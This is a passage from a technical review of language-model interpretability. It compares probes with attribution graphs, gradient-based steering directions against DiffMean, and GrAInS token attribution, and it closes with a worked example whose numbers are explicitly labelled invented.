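| Sentiment, 21 | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning, 15 | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

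Removing the features found only in the probe's graph moved the probe's score towards or past zero, and for three of the concepts it never changed the next word. Removing the features found only in the next word's graph nearly always changed that word and hardly affected the probe's score. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits.

The last column shows that this conclusion is too strong. The shared features make up 46–60% of the probe's graph, and for every concept except sentiment, removing them changed the probe's score more than removing the features found only in the probe's graph. The model therefore does some computation that contributes to the probe's score but not to predicting the next word, though a large part contributes to both.

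The order of the layers may also explain some of the separation. A feature in layer 20 can affect the next word but not a probe at layer 14. If the word's graph includes such features, removing them cannot change the probe's score, whatever they represent. The word's graph also has 300 to 540 features of its own, and removing that many at once could change the next word for many reasons. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features would be a useful control.

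On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result was similar for the features found in only one graph. For truthfulness, removing the probe's own features had no effect. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, barely better than guessing, so there was little for attribution to explain.

#### What the graphs reveal about the probes

The most practical results are the features themselves, because several look like the shortcuts that probes are prone to:

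- For toxicity, two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs, so the probe relies heavily on vocabulary.
- For sentiment, the most informative feature appears in 87 of 100 prompts and is almost equally active for positive and negative reviews. It seems to recognise the type of text, not the opinion.
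- For reasoning, one feature appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the simple recall prompts. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", a form of question common in the reasoning dataset.
- For truthfulness, one of the main features responds to names of places. Many of the false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country.

Validation accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. The reasoning probe was 87.6% accurate on validation data, but it might do much worse on prompts that reason without comparing two options. The graph suggests building a new test set from such prompts.

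Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy from 35 statistics of its graph, such as how much of the influence passes through a few features. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91. With the layer number as the only predictor, the correlation was 0.08, but it rose to 0.59 after they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, so depth explains much of the variation within a concept. They suggest using graph structure to judge, without labels, how well a model encodes a concept. That would save little work here, because building the graph requires a trained probe and training the probe requires labels.

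### Directions built from averaged gradients

A gradient taken on one passage may not apply to others. If the gradients for many examples of a concept point in roughly the same direction, their average may also work on new text. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tested this on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

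Each example has a context that ends just before a word expressing the concept, and an alternative to that word. In a sentence about Carl, for instance, the actual next word might be "he" and the alternative "she". The tasks cover pronouns (gender, number and person), emotion, race, religion, facts about cities, the language of a sentence, and five algorithmic patterns such as completing a repeated sequence.

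For each pair of words, Drechsel and Herbold subtract one of three signals:

- *Activation values* are the hidden representations after the model has read each word. Their average difference is DiffMean if both classes are equally common.
- *Activation gradients* are the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to the hidden representation just before the word.
- *Parameter gradients* are the gradients of the same loss with respect to the model's weights.

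The subtraction has a convenient effect on the gradients. Let $z_F$ and $z_A$ be the model's raw scores for the actual and the alternative word. The loss for a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, which equals minus its raw score plus a term that is the same for all words. That term cancels, leaving

$$\nabla_h\mathcal L_F-\nabla_h\mathcal L_A=-\nabla_h(z_F-z_A).$$

The result is, up to sign, the direction in which a small step most increases one word's logit relative to the other's. The final softmax therefore cannot make this gradient vanish, even when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

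A small example shows why this direction can steer better than DiffMean. Suppose reading "she" instead of "he" changes a hidden representation by (4, 0.5), where the first entry records the word just read and the second influences the next word, and the preference for "she" as the *next* word has gradient (0.1, 2). A step of length 1 raises that preference by 0.35 along the DiffMean direction and by 2.0 along the gradient. DiffMean has less effect because its direction lies mostly along the first entry, which barely changes the preference for the next word.

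The averaged activation gradient is close to the first training step of a supervised steering vector that starts at zero, although training the vector also uses gradients at earlier tokens. Adding the averaged parameter gradient to the weights amounts to one large fine-tuning step. Both directions therefore resemble existing methods that steer by training on the model's predictions, but computing them takes only one pass over the examples.

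Drechsel and Herbold combine each signal with two ways of extracting a direction. One is the plain average of the differences. The other trains a tiny encoder, which compresses a signal $S$ to a single number, and a decoder, which predicts the difference between the two signals from that number:

$$z=\tanh(w_e\cdot S+b_e),\qquad \text{predicted difference}=b_d+w_d\,z .$$

The encoder's output is the detection score, and the decoder provides the steering direction. Pairing each of the three signals with each of the two estimators gives six methods, and SAE features serve as a seventh for comparison.

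#### How the scores work

The detection score is the lowest of up to four numbers. Two are AUROCs, one against neutral text and one against the hardest rival class. The others are the shares of neutral and rival examples that the detector correctly rejects at a cut-off chosen on separate data. Taking the lowest number makes the score much stricter than an average AUROC. For example, a detector for female pronouns with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97 scores only 0.70 if it rejects 96% of neutral texts but 70% of male pronouns.

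The intervention score is the average of the increase in the target word's probability from steering towards it and the decrease from steering away from it. If steering towards "she" raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.16, and steering away lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30, the score is $(0.06+0.20)/2=0.13$.

To avoid rewarding methods that damage the model, Drechsel and Herbold limit the strength of steering. They require $1/(1+\text{NLL})$, where $\text{NLL}$ is the average loss per token on neutral text, to stay at or above 99% of its original value. If the original loss is 3, it can rise by only about 0.04. AxBench has no such limit, though its fluency rating serves a similar purpose.

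#### Which signal worked best

Across the ten models, DiffMean was the best method for detection, and the average of parameter gradients was the best for intervention. Intervening with the average of activation gradients had about twice the effect of intervening with DiffMean, although both methods add a vector to the same hidden representations. SAE features produced the weakest interventions of the seven main methods.

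Drechsel and Herbold also tested a logistic probe and ReFT-r1 on five of the models and eight of the tasks. These are the averages of their published results for that subset:

| Method | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| DiffMean | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Average activation gradient | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Average parameter gradient | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.81 | 0.05 |
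| Encoder–decoder on parameter gradients | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The probe detects concepts very well but steers poorly, as in AxBench. The ranking of the methods is less stable on individual tasks. On Mistral-7B, DiffMean steered the gender of pronouns better than the activation gradient did (0.38 against 0.25), and the probe was the best of these seven methods at steering a city's country (0.43). No method could steer the language of a sentence much, and most effects there were below 0.03.

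The encoder and decoder were rarely worth the extra training. With gradients, they made detection worse and usually did not improve intervention. With activation values, they improved intervention but made detection worse. A hybrid that encoded activations and decoded parameter gradients generally beat the other encoder–decoder methods but did not consistently beat the plain averages. Using one direction to detect and another to steer is simpler and has so far worked about as well.

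Gradient methods do better partly because of token position. DiffMean uses the representation after the word, but steering has to act before it. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE features by their activity just before the word, the average intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods' scores.

The choice of layer matters more. For each plain average, they used detection on separate data to choose between each single layer and all layers together, then kept that choice for steering. With all layers together, the advantage of activation gradients over DiffMean largely disappeared. Using the best single layer for detection raised the activation gradient's intervention score by 0.072 on average but lowered DiffMean's by 0.028. Choosing layers by detection therefore put DiffMean at a disadvantage in steering, which may explain some of the twofold gap. Choosing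 each method's layer by how well it steers would be a fairer test.

#### Why the results do not carry over to AxBench

These numbers aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, where gradients did badly. AxBench uses whole passages and whole answers, whereas Drechsel and Herbold know which word expresses the concept and measure steering by the probability of that word. For example, ReFT-r1 was among the best detectors in AxBench but does poorly in Drechsel and Herbold's benchmark, partly because its training never contrasts a class with competing classes.

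The intervention score also suits gradients particularly well, because the gradient direction comes from the model's preference between two words and the score measures the probability of one of them. The directions do generalise to new contexts, but raising the probability of "she" is a narrower task than writing a good answer about a concept. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge that their test does not cover longer texts.

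Their gradient detectors show that gradients can contain usable information about a concept. To score a text, they compute the gradient of the loss on the actual next word and take its cosine with the learned direction, whereas AxBench's I×G keeps only the gradient's size. However, their loss includes the word that expresses the concept, which makes the task easier. A fair test on AxBench would take the gradient of the classification head's raw score and compare its direction with an average from labelled passages.

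### Letting attribution choose the tokens

Gradients can also help to build a steering vector without supplying its direction. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use IG to find the few tokens that matter most and then measure what the model's hidden representations lose without them. Their method, GrAInS, starts from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same input $x$, such as a true and a false answer to a question. The output to explain is

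$$f(x)=\log P(y_{\text{preferred}}\mid x)-\log P(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x).$$

The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute IG for every input token and add up the entries with their signs.
2. Pick the three tokens with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
3. Replace each group in turn with the baseline input, and record how the last token's hidden representation changes at every layer.
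4. Repeat this for 50 examples. For each group and layer, take the first principal component of the changes, which is the direction along which they vary most.
5. Subtract the component for the harmful tokens from the one for the helpful tokens, and use the result as the steering vector.

During generation, GrAInS adds this vector at every layer and token, then rescales each hidden representation to its original length. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose both signs before subtracting, for example by making each component point in the same general direction as the average change.

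On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.2% to 47.4%. Contrastive activation addition, a DiffMean method, reached 44.6%. The two methods differed more in their side effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 69% with GrAInS but fell to 51% with contrastive activation addition. GrAInS also rescales the representations, which contrastive activation addition does not, so the difference on MMLU may not come from choosing better tokens.

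In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues change only how the method picks tokens, to isolate the effect of the tokens themselves. One of the alternatives, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| How GrAInS picks tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | FaithEval (faithfulness to a given text) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
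| Random tokens | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| IG, 5 steps | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Using random tokens gives about a third of IG's gain on TruthfulQA, so some of the benefit comes from other parts of the procedure. The remaining gain depends on attribution, and IG does clearly better than the plain gradient. Attribution methods are rarely tested like this, by how useful they are for another task. The size of the Toxigen gain is uncertain, because the unsteered model scores 48.1% in this comparison but 51.2% in the main results.

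IG works here with only five steps, the same number that was hard to justify for AxBench's larger model. GrAInS can use rougher scores because it only needs to pick a few tokens per example, and it combines 50 examples. Accuracy on TruthfulQA peaked at three tokens per example for Llama and five for Qwen. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed that the signs of the scores were meaningful, since removing the lowest-scoring tokens raised the model's preference for the true answer and removing the highest-scoring ones lowered it.

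Other choices mattered about as much as the attribution method. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the principal component with a plain average reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA from 59.9% to 56.2%, and steering only the last token of the prompt reduced it to 53.9%. A vector built from Toxigen transferred to a different set of prompts, where it lowered Qwen's toxicity from 4.18 to 1.15. Contrastive activation addition lowered it to 2.89.

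### A procedure from detection to confirmation

To study a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, we can search the whole collection with a probe, use attribution to explain the passages the probe flags, and then edit the text to check the explanation. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose a linear probe at layer 10 scores every token, and the highest token score is the score of the passage. A cut-off of 3.0 keeps false alarms rare on ordinary text. The probe gives this passage 6.2:

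> We left the car at the Presidio and walked out over the Golden Gate Bridge before the fog came in.

The highest score occurs at "fog", perhaps because attention carried information about the bridge there. To find out, we differentiate the score at "fog" with respect to the word embeddings. The gradient passes back through layers 1 to 10, so the upper layers play no part. We use the raw score, sum the IG entries with their signs and treat each name as one phrase. If the baseline input scores 0, the attributions add up to 6.2:

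| Part of the passage | Attribution |
|---|---|
| the Presidio | 2.9 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 3.0 |
| fog | 0.2 |
| everything else | 0.1 |

The word "fog" contributes almost nothing to the probe's score, and nearly half of the score comes from the mention of the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. To check this, we replace the phrases with ordinary ones, which keeps the text natural, and run the probe again. The last column gives the scores of a second probe, discussed below.

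| Version of the passage | First probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| "the Presidio" becomes "the station" | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" becomes "old pier" | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Both changes | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The first probe still flags the passage after the bridge is replaced, because the score of 4.4 is above the cut-off. The probe has learned to recognise San Francisco. The edits also correct the attribution, which put the bridge's share of the score at 3.0, while replacing the bridge lowers the score by only 1.8. Replacing both phrases lowers the score by 5.9, more than the sum of the separate drops (2.8 and 1.8), so either phrase can partly substitute for the other, which a single attribution score per phrase cannot show.

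The remedy is to add to the negative examples passages about San Francisco that don't mention the bridge, and train the probe again. Replacing the Presidio then hardly changes the retrained probe's score, while replacing the bridge lowers it well below the cut-off.

One passage is weak evidence, so the same check should cover a few hundred flagged passages. The results can be summarized by comparing the share that fall below the cut-off after losing their highest-scoring phrase with the share that do so after losing a random phrase of similar length. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into unrelated passages to see whether the probe flags them also helps. The comparison should also include attributions for passages without the concept. Otherwise, a feature like the one Palit and colleagues found for sentiment, which is active whatever the opinion, could be mistaken for evidence of the concept.

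Running the probe first, then IG only on the passages it flags, reduces computation. For a million passages, the probe needs one forward pass through ten layers per passage. If it flags 1% of them, IG with 50 steps takes 500,000 forward and backward passes through those layers, compared with 50 million for the whole collection.

#### Testing whether the model uses the concept

The edits test only the probe, which is enough for a search. To test whether the model uses the same information when it writes, we need an output from the model itself. With a prompt such as "The most famous bridge in San Francisco is the", we can differentiate the model's raw score for "Golden" minus its raw score for "Bay", and compare the highest-ranked features with those that rank highest for the probe's score. Features on both lists are the best candidates for an intervention. We can remove them, check how far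 each score falls, and repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen active features.

The probe's direction is a poor first choice for making the model write about the bridge. A better approach is to collect contexts where "Golden" and an alternative are both plausible, average the gradients of the model's preference for "Golden" over the alternative, and compare the resulting direction with DiffMean. The layer and strength for each direction should be chosen by how well it steers on separate prompts. The final test should use complete answers, because a vector that makes "Golden" the likelier next word could just as easily produce a paragraph about golden retrievers.
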